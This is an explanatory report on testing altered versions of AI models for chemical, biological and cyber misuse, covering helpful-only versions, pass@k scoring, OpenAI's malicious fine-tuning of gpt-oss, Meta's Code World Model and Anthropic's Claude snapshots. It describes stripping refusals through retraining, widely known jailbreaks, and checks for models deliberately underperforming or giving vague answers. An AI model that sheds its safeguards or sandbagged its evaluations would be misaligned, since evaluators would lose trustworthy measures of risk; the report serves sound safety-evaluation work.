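# Testing altered versions of AI models for chemical, biological and cyber misuse

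## The versions of a model that an evaluator can test

Before a company releases a large AI model, its staff and sometimes outside testers check whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or break into computer systems. They call such a test a dangerous capability evaluation. Its result depends on which version of the model they test. A version is the combination of weights (the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that hold what the model has learned), safeguards, tools and computing budget that a model has during a test.

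Versions of the same model can score very differently on the same test, as an invented and harmless example shows. A company sells schools a chatbot that it has trained to decline questions from graded exams. A teacher tries it on a hundred questions from old mathematics papers. The released version, the form that customers get with its safeguards in place, declines eighty questions and gets fifteen of the rest right. For its own tests, the company also keeps a helpful-only version, which its engineers trained to answer the requests that the released version refuses. This version gets 55 of the hundred right. When an engineer gives it a calculator and lets it check its work, it gets 70, and after further training on a few thousand worked solutions, it gets 85. All four scores are accurate, but a pupil could get 85 right answers from the chatbot only if someone with skill and time had worked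 on it first, compared with 15 today.

Real models show such gaps too. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that only approved organisations can use. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), the company did no further training and changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. (A system card is a developer's published account of a model's tests and safeguards.) On a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%.

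The weights are identical, so the fifteen-point gap has to come from what surrounds them. Developers distinguish model-level safeguards, which are refusals trained into the weights, from system-level safeguards, which are the filters and monitoring they place around the model. Anthropic likewise offers one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos has the looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

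### Basic terms

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which has learned to continue text and little else. Given an exam question, a base model may write another question instead of answering, because the exam papers it learned from list one question after another. Developers then train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on selected data or tasks, such as the worked solutions in the school example.

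A snapshot is a copy of the model that the developer saves during training. A snapshot of the school chatbot from halfway through training might handle fractions but fail at geometry. Snapshots let evaluators start before training ends, but the finished model may be stronger or weaker than the one they tested. According to thezvi, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received an early version of an Anthropic model that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

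A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, retries or helper agents. For the exam, it might pass the model's sums to a calculator, return the results and prompt the model to check its answer. Building a good scaffold is one part of elicitation, the work an evaluator does to get a model to show its full ability. Asking the chatbot to write out each step before it answers is a smaller part. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also lists generating several answers and choosing the best, and having copies of a model criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

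Nobody has settled how much elicitation is enough. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) aim for as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make. They concede that an evaluator can always find one more improvement, so there is no natural stopping point.

What counts as comparable effort depends on the threat model, a stated account of who might misuse the model and with what skill, money and access. The fine-tuned chatbot hardly matters if the school is worried about a pupil with one evening, a free account and no programming skill, but it is the version to test if the school is worried about a tutoring firm that employs engineers.

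Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. If pupils with textbooks and a search engine average 60 marks on a test, and pupils who also have a chatbot average 75, the uplift is 15 marks, regardless of what the chatbot would score by itself.

Evaluators often cannot test directly for the harm they fear. Shah and colleagues point out that no one can ethically test whether an amateur can build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. Evaluators therefore use a proxy evaluation, a harmless test of a skill that a harmful project would also need. For example, the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), says that the firm Sequitur Research had the model work through a simulated laboratory task with three benign organisms. A good result on a proxy shows that the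 model has one necessary skill, but a harmful project would need others that the proxy doesn't test.

Developers then compare results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which their framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses one threshold for the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and a higher one for novel weapons (CB-2), and treats the model as having reached only CB-1. OpenAI's corresponding levels are High and Critical. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High for biology and chemistry and at Critical for cybersecurity.

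### Three reasons for a low score

A model can score low because it refuses, because the test setup is weak, or because it lacks the ability. An evaluator can't tell which from the score alone and has to test a different version of the model to find out.

When a model refuses a test, the natural check is to run the test on its helpful-only version. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one long-form biology test simply because it refused, so the score gave no information about what the model knew. Removing refusals does not always reveal a hidden ability, though. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running a simulated influence campaign, the fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version still fell well short of what an autonomous operation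 would need, which the refusal alone could not have shown.

Without a helpful-only version, an evaluator can still compute an upper bound on the model's score by counting every refusal as a correct answer. Infobae reports that OpenAI did this for GPT-Rosalind-6 and got 85.0%, above the 80% that the company takes as an indication of High capability. Without the adjustment, the score was 78.3%. The adjusted score probably overstates the model's ability, but in a safety test an overestimate is less harmful than an underestimate.

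Some refusals are also hard to spot, since a model can give a vague or deliberately wrong answer. Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for such answers, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. It drew 1,000 test transcripts at random from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded them for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness.

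When the test setup is weak, the remedy is better prompts, tools or scaffolds, with no change to the weights. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which two researchers raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason in steps. The first score alone would have badly understated the model's ability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, observe that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot build scaffolds suited to the model or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons.

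Lack of ability is the hardest of the three to establish. One success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator gave up too early. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore asks developers who claim inability to show that the model still fails the proxy tasks after being fine-tuned on them. This is the main use of a fine-tuned version in testing. However, the worked examples used for fine-tuning may not suit the model, or the training may not carry over to new tasks, as *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) warns. Fine-tuning also doesn't show what a model could do with tools or inside a scaffold, as *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) points out. An evaluator who wants to argue inability therefore also needs to test the fine-tuned version with good tools.

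A model's success after fine-tuning is ambiguous, because a short training run may uncover an ability the model already had, while a very large run can teach it a new one. Whether this difference matters depends on who could carry out the same training.

### Hosted models and downloadable weights

Most people use a hosted model, whose weights stay on the provider's computers. They can rewrite their prompts, connect tools, build a scaffold and try again as many times as they can afford. Meanwhile, the provider can watch for misuse, close accounts and change the safeguards.

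Anyone can download, run and retrain an open-weight model, because its parameters, or weights, are public. The download does not include the provider's filters and monitoring, and users can alter the refusals trained into the weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under a search term for models stripped of their refusals. Developers have begun to train models to resist such changes, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it uncertain how well these defences hold against real attackers. Releasing an open-weight model therefore effectively gives the public its fine-tuned versions too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts this, and says that testing should include a reasonable range of the changes a malicious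 party could feasibly make.

Outsiders can sometimes alter closed models too. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an interface, and Charnock and colleagues give GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure as an example. Thieves could also copy a closed model's weights, which is one reason Shah and colleagues want tests on models without safeguards that suppress their abilities.

Scores for a hosted model can also become outdated, so each one needs to include the date of the test. A downloaded copy of the weights stays the same until someone changes it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, now reruns a set of 542 biology prompts on many models to see how their refusals change after release. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most models held steady between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model's score for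 answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%.

Outside evaluators of a closed model can test only what its developer lets them reach. Charnock and colleagues divide this access into three levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator send questions and read answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, and white-box access gives a full view of the internals. Helpful-only versions and snapshots count as black-box access in this scheme because the evaluator still only sends questions and reads answers, but outsiders can get these versions only from the developer. An evaluator without early access has to use the commercial product, where safeguards can hide the model's real ability and usage limits may allow too few runs for a reliable result. If a model's weights are open, outsiders can build the altered versions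 themselves.

### Scoring repeated tries

Anyone who can run a model can also run it again, so a score from a single try may understate what a patient user gets. The usual measure for this is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries. Chen and colleagues introduced it in their paper on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) recounts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence, for one task,

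pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.2, ten failures in a row have a probability of 0.8^10, or about 0.11, and pass@10 is about 0.89.

For a test with many tasks, the evaluator computes pass@k for each task and then takes the average, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Averaging the probabilities first can overstate the result. Suppose a model solves five of a test's ten tasks with p = 0.2 and never solves the other five. Its pass@10 is about 89% on each of the first five and 0% on the others, so the true pass@10 for the test is about 45%. Averaging the probabilities first gives p = 0.1 and a pass@10 of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

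This shortcut overestimates the chance of at least one success whenever k is above 1 and tasks differ in difficulty, because each further increase in p adds less to that chance. The error grows with more tries, and at a hundred tries the shortcut predicts more than 99.9%, while the true figure has levelled off at 50%. Retries cannot help with the five tasks that this version never solves, though a better tool or further training might.

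In practice nobody knows p and the evaluator has to estimate it. Chen and colleagues' method is to run n tries, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and ask how often a random choice of k from those n tries would include a success:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With one success in five tries, a random pair includes the success in four cases out of ten, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.40. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the simple formula gives 0.36. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses simulations to show that the second method is biased; on average it comes out too low.

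Pass@k suits tasks in which success is easy to recognise. In a capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle, the solver looks for a hidden piece of text and can tell when it has been found. The measure means little on multiple-choice questions, because blind guessing among four options gives a pass@10 of about 94% without showing which answer is right. The GPT-Rosalind-6 scores instead use the model's most frequent answer out of 32. The right k also depends on the threat model. Wallace and colleagues note that a well-funded group searching public code for flaws can make hundreds of attempts, while an intruder trying to stay undetected on a live network probably cannot.

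## OpenAI's harmful fine-tuning test before releasing gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight models. Before the release, five of its researchers tried to make the larger model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas where they most feared misuse, then measured the result. They called this malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues published the study on the day of the release.

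Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly estimated possible harm by counting how often a model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that this count describes only the released version, which a determined attacker can alter. OpenAI also had to find out before release how dangerous an attacker could make the model, because it could not recall the weights or add safeguards later.

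The study in effect tested whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss's capabilities to the High threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology. A High result for gpt-oss would have been much harder to reconcile with a release, because the model would lack the filters and monitoring that protect a hosted product.

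### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can retrain gpt-oss extensively but cannot build a model of its quality from scratch. An attacker who could would gain much less from the release.

The two kinds of attacker differ in more than money. OpenAI reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, that would cost about 4.2 million dollars, also a seven-figure sum. The assumed attacker therefore mainly lacks the expertise, the data and the money for the experiments that come before a successful run.

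This attacker also does not match the High threshold, which concerns novices. A novice could not have done the fine-tuning, and Wallace and colleagues note that even assembling some of the training data probably took more expertise than a novice has. They treat their results as an upper bound on what a novice could gain. That bound makes most sense if a skilled group retrains the model and a novice later gets a copy.

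OpenAI's framework also tracks a model's ability to speed up AI research. The researchers did no malicious fine-tuning for this ability because they thought gpt-oss was far below the High level and that a modest amount of extra training would not raise it that far.

### Removing refusals, then training for a task

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its ability on general science questions. They tested this helpful-only version separately to see how much of the model's capability the refusals alone had masked.

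The researchers then trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for cybersecurity, with a browser and a terminal for running commands. They trained both with the in-house system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Few attackers have a system as good, which makes the test more demanding in that respect. The researchers still expected targeted gains rather than a large general improvement, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. They did not publish the retrained weights.

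### Biology results

The main biology tests were four sets of questions, each of which OpenAI had expert scores for. For comparison, the researchers also tested three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and a helpful-only version of o3, which was one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time. The helpful-only o3 stood in for what an attacker might get from a hosted model by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

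| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (most common expert answer) | Between the two | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
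| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The retrained model was good at answering questions in writing but poor at working out why an experiment had failed. Wallace and colleagues noticed this weakness early and created training material to correct it, but the model still fell short of the experts. OpenAI adds that gpt-oss handles only text, which limits its use in laboratory work that depends on seeing what is happening.

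The argument about absolute risk relied largely on the comparison with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and the retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3 on three of the four tests and only one point stronger on the fourth. If OpenAI judged o3 correctly, gpt-oss should be below High too.

SecureBio ran four more tests, on human pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and rare specialist knowledge. According to Wallace and colleagues, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. But in the model card, OpenAI reports that SecureBio found gpt-oss below o3 in overall reliability and depth. That summary also covers design tasks, tasks for AI agents and manual probing by experts, which may explain the difference. SecureBio finished before Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out,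 so DeepSeek R1-0528 was the only rival open-weight model in its comparison.

### Where the biology gains came from

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. Removing refusals mattered mainly on the test with long written answers, the only one of the four that the released version often refused to answer. The score on that test rose from zero to above the expert level. The other three tests ask about ordinary laboratory work, which the model had little reason to refuse, so removing refusals could not raise those scores much.

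A browser helps because many biology questions depend on facts that a model has not memorised but can look up. OpenAI had already seen large gains from browsing in its earlier biology tests. The researchers also tried using more computing during the test, by having many copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question and taking the most popular answer, but the scores did not improve.

These findings suggest that an attacker could get much of the gain for less than the full seven-figure budget. People had already published versions of other open-weight models with the refusals removed, and gpt-oss could use a browser as released, although OpenAI's extra training made it better at this. The specialised training, which only a skilled and well-funded attacker could copy, seems to have contributed less.

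The researchers also checked whether gpt-oss was weak in biology because of what OpenAI had left out of its training data. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several other biology datasets. It had not halved the biology data for its closed model o4-mini, which performed about as well as gpt-oss on general tests, so o4-mini should have done better in biology if the missing data mattered. The researchers removed o4-mini's refusals with the same training material they had used on gpt-oss, and the two models scored about the same in biology.

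Wallace and colleagues conclude that reducing the data brought no easy safety gain. They also see a more reassuring possibility, that an attacker could not gain much just by training gpt-oss on more biology texts. The comparison is weak evidence for either conclusion, because the two models differ in other ways and halving a dataset leaves much of it in place. It provides little evidence about filtering that removes nearly all the relevant material. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents might raise the model's abilities more than their own training did.

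### Cyber results

Malicious fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. The researchers trained gpt-oss on easier capture-the-flag tasks and kept a professional-level set for the final test. Its score on that set rose slightly, within the margin of error. In OpenAI's model card, the retrained version scored three percentage points below o3 on these tasks.

No model, including o3, completed any of five cyber ranges without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that hints led to some successes, but OpenAI states in the model card that no model solved a scenario even with hints. The accounts may differ because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final snapshot of gpt-oss, while the model card covers the release version.

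The two changes that helped in biology did little to help in cybersecurity. According to Wallace and colleagues, the original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tests. The retrained model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The researchers had blocked websites that contained solutions. The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, guessed when it should have kept working, or abandoned promising approaches, problems that had little to do with security knowledge.

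Better software around the model, known as a scaffold, might correct some of these faults. The researchers acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and that other teams had got better results by letting a model delegate work to helper agents. They tried a few additions, such as training gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful attempts and having gpt-oss propose several next steps and pick the best. None of these added more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss level with o3.

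They also estimated what persistence alone could achieve. The simple pass@k formula treats every try as independent, but a model that fails once is likely to repeat its mistake. Wallace and colleagues therefore used

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance of success on one try and α reflects how closely the tries resemble one another. With α = 1 this is the simple formula. With α = 0.5, a hundred tries are worth only ten independent ones, so a model with p = 0.2 needs a hundred tries to reach a success rate of about 89%. After fitting the curve to their results, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per task to solve 75% of the professional set.

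They call this estimate naive, and it could be far too low. The formula uses a single p for the whole test, so it makes no allowance for tasks that gpt-oss can never solve, and with enough of those the model would not reach 75% at all. On the other hand, a better scaffold could raise p and bring the number down. (The caption to the paper's plot gives a target of 50%, also after hundreds of tries, so the exact number deserves little weight.)

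In the cybersecurity tests, the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3. They did not run other open-weight models and had no scores from human professionals, though they expected a professional to solve all the ranges and most of the other tasks. The results are therefore evidence that gpt-oss was below High, but they do not show whether it was more capable than models people could already download.

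### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI argued that gpt-oss posed little marginal risk in biology, meaning that it would add little to the risk from existing models and tools. Wallace and colleagues gave this argument more weight than OpenAI had in previous releases, reasoning that a developer can do little about an open-weight model once it is released.

When Wallace and colleagues ran the released gpt-oss without a browser, another open-weight model scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. The retrained version of gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they describe the net new harm as limited.

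One objection is that OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. The researchers used special prompts to get past the three rival models' refusals, but did not give those models the same tools. Wallace and colleagues accept that they underestimated what the rival models could do in the worst case.

This flaw strengthens OpenAI's conclusion. Suppose the retrained gpt-oss scores 50 on a test and an unmodified rival scores 47. If the same training would raise the rival's score to 49, gpt-oss is only one point ahead. If it would raise the score to 52, gpt-oss adds nothing. As long as the training doesn't make the rival worse, gpt-oss can add at most three points.

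The limit of three points holds only if OpenAI's fine-tuning was about as effective as an attacker's would be. If an attacker could raise gpt-oss's score to 60, the comparison understates the added risk. Wallace and colleagues list reasons their fine-tuning may have fallen short, including small training sets, simple tools and the missing biology documents. The conclusion that gpt-oss posed little marginal risk therefore depends more on how well OpenAI trained its own model than on how fairly it treated the other models.

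Test scores also leave out practical differences between models. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to run and fine-tune and how often it makes things up. OpenAI says the larger gpt-oss fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. If a rival with the same score needs a rack of hardware, releasing gpt-oss gives more people access to that ability even though the best available score hasn't changed.

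The baseline can also change during the assessment. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and OpenAI cited them as confirmation that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. By this measure, gpt-oss became less risky because other companies had released stronger models.

Wallace and colleagues warn that this reasoning could allow a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, to carry open-weight models to High or Critical. For example, High might correspond to a score of 60 on a test where the best open-weight model scores 40. If each new release added two points, every developer could truthfully say that its model added little, but after ten releases the public could download a model at the threshold. The researchers therefore want developers to consider absolute risk as well,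 which requires a threshold that stays fixed as other models improve.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method before the release. They made 22 recommendations, including 17 from METR, and OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the 22.

According to its October 2025 post, METR reviewed a draft of the paper under a nondisclosure agreement (METR, 2025). It also read a description of the training data and transcripts from o4-mini, on which OpenAI had first tried malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether to release gpt-oss. OpenAI also had to approve the post. At its request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, but METR says that its conclusions did not change.

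Several of the recommendations concerned the test on errors in published laboratory procedures. METR thought this test might determine whether a model counted as High, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. An earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected the test, reran all the models and added similar training material. It also added a test based on procedures not available online, and reported more clearly when a model had failed because it refused.

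OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's table shows eight. METR lists five of the six recommendations it considered most urgent as implemented and the other as partly addressed.

That last recommendation was to have clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI answered that it decides holistically, weighing test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

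On the multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, OpenAI reports that every model it tested beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%, but none beat the 80% scored by the experts' most common answers. A model could therefore pass or fail depending on which expert score OpenAI uses. Outsiders don't know which one it uses, and they can't check the judgment that o3 was below High, on which the comparison with gpt-oss depends.

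METR points to another gap, which is that OpenAI's threat model excludes developers with more money than the assumed attacker. A well-funded biology start-up could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights. People with bad intentions could then build on those weights, even if the start-up had none. METR was not asked to assess this case. The finding that gpt-oss stayed below High therefore applies to a seven-figure retraining effort and may not hold for a larger one.

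### Meta's assessment of Code World Model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model, an open-weight model for writing and reasoning about computer code, with three open-weight models from 2025: Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and the larger gpt-oss. Unlike OpenAI, Meta did not fine-tune any of the models for harm, though it tried different prompts and gave the models tools for some of the tests. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It acknowledged that a fuller cyber assessment would include malicious fine-tuning and said it planned to include this in future reports.

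Code World Model generally scored at or below the others. With ten tries per task, it solved 10 of 40 professional capture-the-flag tasks, while gpt-oss solved 11. None of the four models fully broke into any of the ten practice machines. On virology troubleshooting questions, Code World Model scored 23.8%, gpt-oss 40.7% and human experts 22%. Meta concluded that the model added no frontier risk beyond what was already available, and released it.

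Meta's assumption about the attacker is hard to defend for an open-weight model. Thousands of models with their refusals removed are already available for download, so a malicious user doesn't need to know how to train one.

Refusals may also have lowered some scores in Meta's tests. Models sometimes described in general terms how to solve a security task without carrying out the steps, which Meta thinks may be an effect of safety training. gpt-oss gave several such answers and solved none of the hardest tasks in the capture-the-flag set. Wallace and colleagues had found no refusals from gpt-oss in their cyber tests, but a count of outright refusals might miss answers like these. Testing a helpful-only version of each model would have shown how much this behaviour affected the scores.

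Meta may still be right about the marginal risk. Anyone who can fine-tune Code World Model can also fine-tune gpt-oss, which was well ahead in virology before any harmful training, so a retrained gpt-oss would probably remain the better choice for an attacker interested in biology. But Meta did not test this, and Code World Model might gain more from harmful training, especially in cybersecurity, where the two models started close together.

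OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by pointing to DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models. Meta then justified releasing Code World Model partly by pointing to gpt-oss, which had become part of the baseline. Code World Model did not raise the frontier, so no harm follows from this one case. But the next developer to make this argument can use a baseline that includes every earlier release.

### Open-weight models since August 2025

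The gpt-oss results describe open-weight models in the summer of 2025, when a comparison with o3 was enough to place a model below High. A common estimate puts the best open-weight models six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. If that lag also holds in biology, then by about July 2026 open-weight models will have caught up with ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI treated as High a year earlier. Outside groups have since tested much newer open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

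Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach High. Malicious fine-tuning can show when a model has reached that level, but it doesn't make the model safe to release. To make release safe, they suggested developing models that resist harmful retraining and investing more widely in society's defences against biological and cyber attacks.

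## Closed models tested without their refusals

Anyone who downloads gpt-oss can remove its refusals, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to test it without them. The reason is less obvious for a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude, because the public never gets the weights or a helpful-only version. Anthropic still relies on helpful-only versions in its tests for chemical and biological weapons, and has also used them to test whether Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign.

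Testing a helpful-only version of a model shows whether a low score comes from refusal or inability. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, later safety-trained snapshots scored low on three tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They refused so often that their scores were a poor measure of their ability. The helpful-only snapshot did not refuse these tasks and scored highly.

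The version also approximates what people would have if they got past the safeguards. Some use a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that makes it answer requests it was trained to refuse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that many effective jailbreaks are widely known and work on most of today's models unless filters also protect them. Others might steal the weights and run the model without its filters. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that a highly sophisticated, well-funded state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt.

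Anthropic reports, from limited testing, that many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, often much worse. Someone using a jailbreak would therefore probably get less help than the helpful-only version's score suggests. Someone who stole the model might get more, because they could train it further for a particular task.

### Combining scores across snapshots

Anthropic tested several safety-trained snapshots of Opus 4.6, several helpful-only snapshots, and the release candidate, the version it planned to release. No snapshot was best at everything. Some did better on weapons-related tests and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work, so Anthropic included all the snapshots' scores in its final assessment. For each automated weapons-related test, it reported the highest score any of them reached.

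Combining the highest score on each test from different snapshots can produce a set of scores that no single snapshot achieved. For example, if one snapshot scores 80 on a biology test and 40 on a chemistry test, and another scores 50 and 70, the combined record is 80 and 70.

Combining scores from several snapshots does no harm when the aim is to rule an ability out. If even the best snapshot falls below the threshold, the released model very probably does too. A combined score above the threshold is weaker evidence, because the released model may not have reached it. Anthropic therefore treats such a result as a sign that the test can no longer rule the ability out, and looks at other evidence.

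Taking the highest score also tends to overestimate ability, because chance raises some scores. If five snapshots all have a true score of 50, and chance typically moves each measured score by about 5 points, the highest of the five will average about 56. In a safety test, overestimating is the more cautious error. The method does not correct for a fault that affects every snapshot, such as a poor set of tools, because then the highest score is too low as well.

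Anthropic also checked whether any ability had faded during training. It looked for tasks on which an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile score was above a later snapshot's 70th-percentile score, so that even a fairly poor run of the earlier one beat a fairly good run of the later one. Eight of about 200 tasks met this condition:

- Three were the weapons-related tasks that later snapshots had refused.
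- Two were AI research tasks on which every snapshot still did well.
- One was a cybersecurity task, where Anthropic blamed a quirk that disappeared when the model had more room to work.
- Two were weapons-related tasks with very few refusals, on which some later snapshots simply did worse.

Anthropic did not fully understand the last two cases. A brief investigation suggested harmless variation in behaviour, and Anthropic found no transcript in which the model deliberately underperformed. It says its checks could easily miss subtle underperformance that the model never mentions in its reasoning. Using the highest score at least prevents a late drop on one task from hiding an ability that an earlier snapshot showed.

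The *Risk Report* goes further and uses scores from other models. On one long virology task, Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, just below the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as a sign of concern. The report's summary for Opus 4.6 instead gives 0.89, which it labels as the score of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is reasonable if the newer model is stronger overall and its lower score reflects how it answered rather than what it can do. But the summary therefore combines the abilities of a family of models, so a reader who wants Opus 4.6's own results has to check the system card.

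The cybersecurity tests of Opus 4.6 did not depend on a helpful-only version in the same way. Anthropic watched for refusals and saw no loss of performance from them. It gave the model up to 30 tries at each task.

### One early snapshot for the slowest tests

By the time Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, its automated biology tests could no longer show whether the model could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources, the level Anthropic then called CBRN-4. The model had exceeded most of the thresholds below which Anthropic could rule out such help. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on experts who probed the model for dangerous help and on trials with human participants.

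Those tests take days or weeks, too long to repeat on every snapshot. Anthropic ran them on a single helpful-only version made from an earlier snapshot. It took the best score from many snapshots only on the automated tests, which no longer decided whether Opus 4.6 was below CBRN-4. The decision that it was below rested largely on tests of that one earlier version.

Anthropic responds that the early version and the released model scored similarly on the automated tests. This is useful evidence, since those tests would probably have revealed a large gap in knowledge or reasoning. But two versions that do equally well on short tasks can still differ in how much they help someone over several days, for example in keeping track of a plan or recovering from a mistake. If the last stage of training improved those skills, the slow tests would have understated what the released model could do.

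### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model weights under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had extra filters for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant filters lifted and was for a small number of vetted partners. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

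Anthropic had lifted filters around Mythos 5, but the model's weights still had their safety training, so it is not a helpful-only version. For tests that this training might disrupt, Anthropic used a separate helpful-only version from an earlier snapshot.

| Risk | Tests | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons (CB-1) | Automated tests | Earlier helpful-only version |
| Known and novel chemical and biological weapons | Probing by experts, trials with participants | Earlier helpful-only version |
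| Novel biological weapons (CB-2) | Automated design and prediction tasks | Final Mythos 5 |
| Novel biological weapons (CB-2) | Exercise on protecting a crop from disease | Final Mythos 5 |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic's own tests | Final Mythos 5, filters off |
| Cyberattacks | Tests by the AI Security Institute | Early snapshots |

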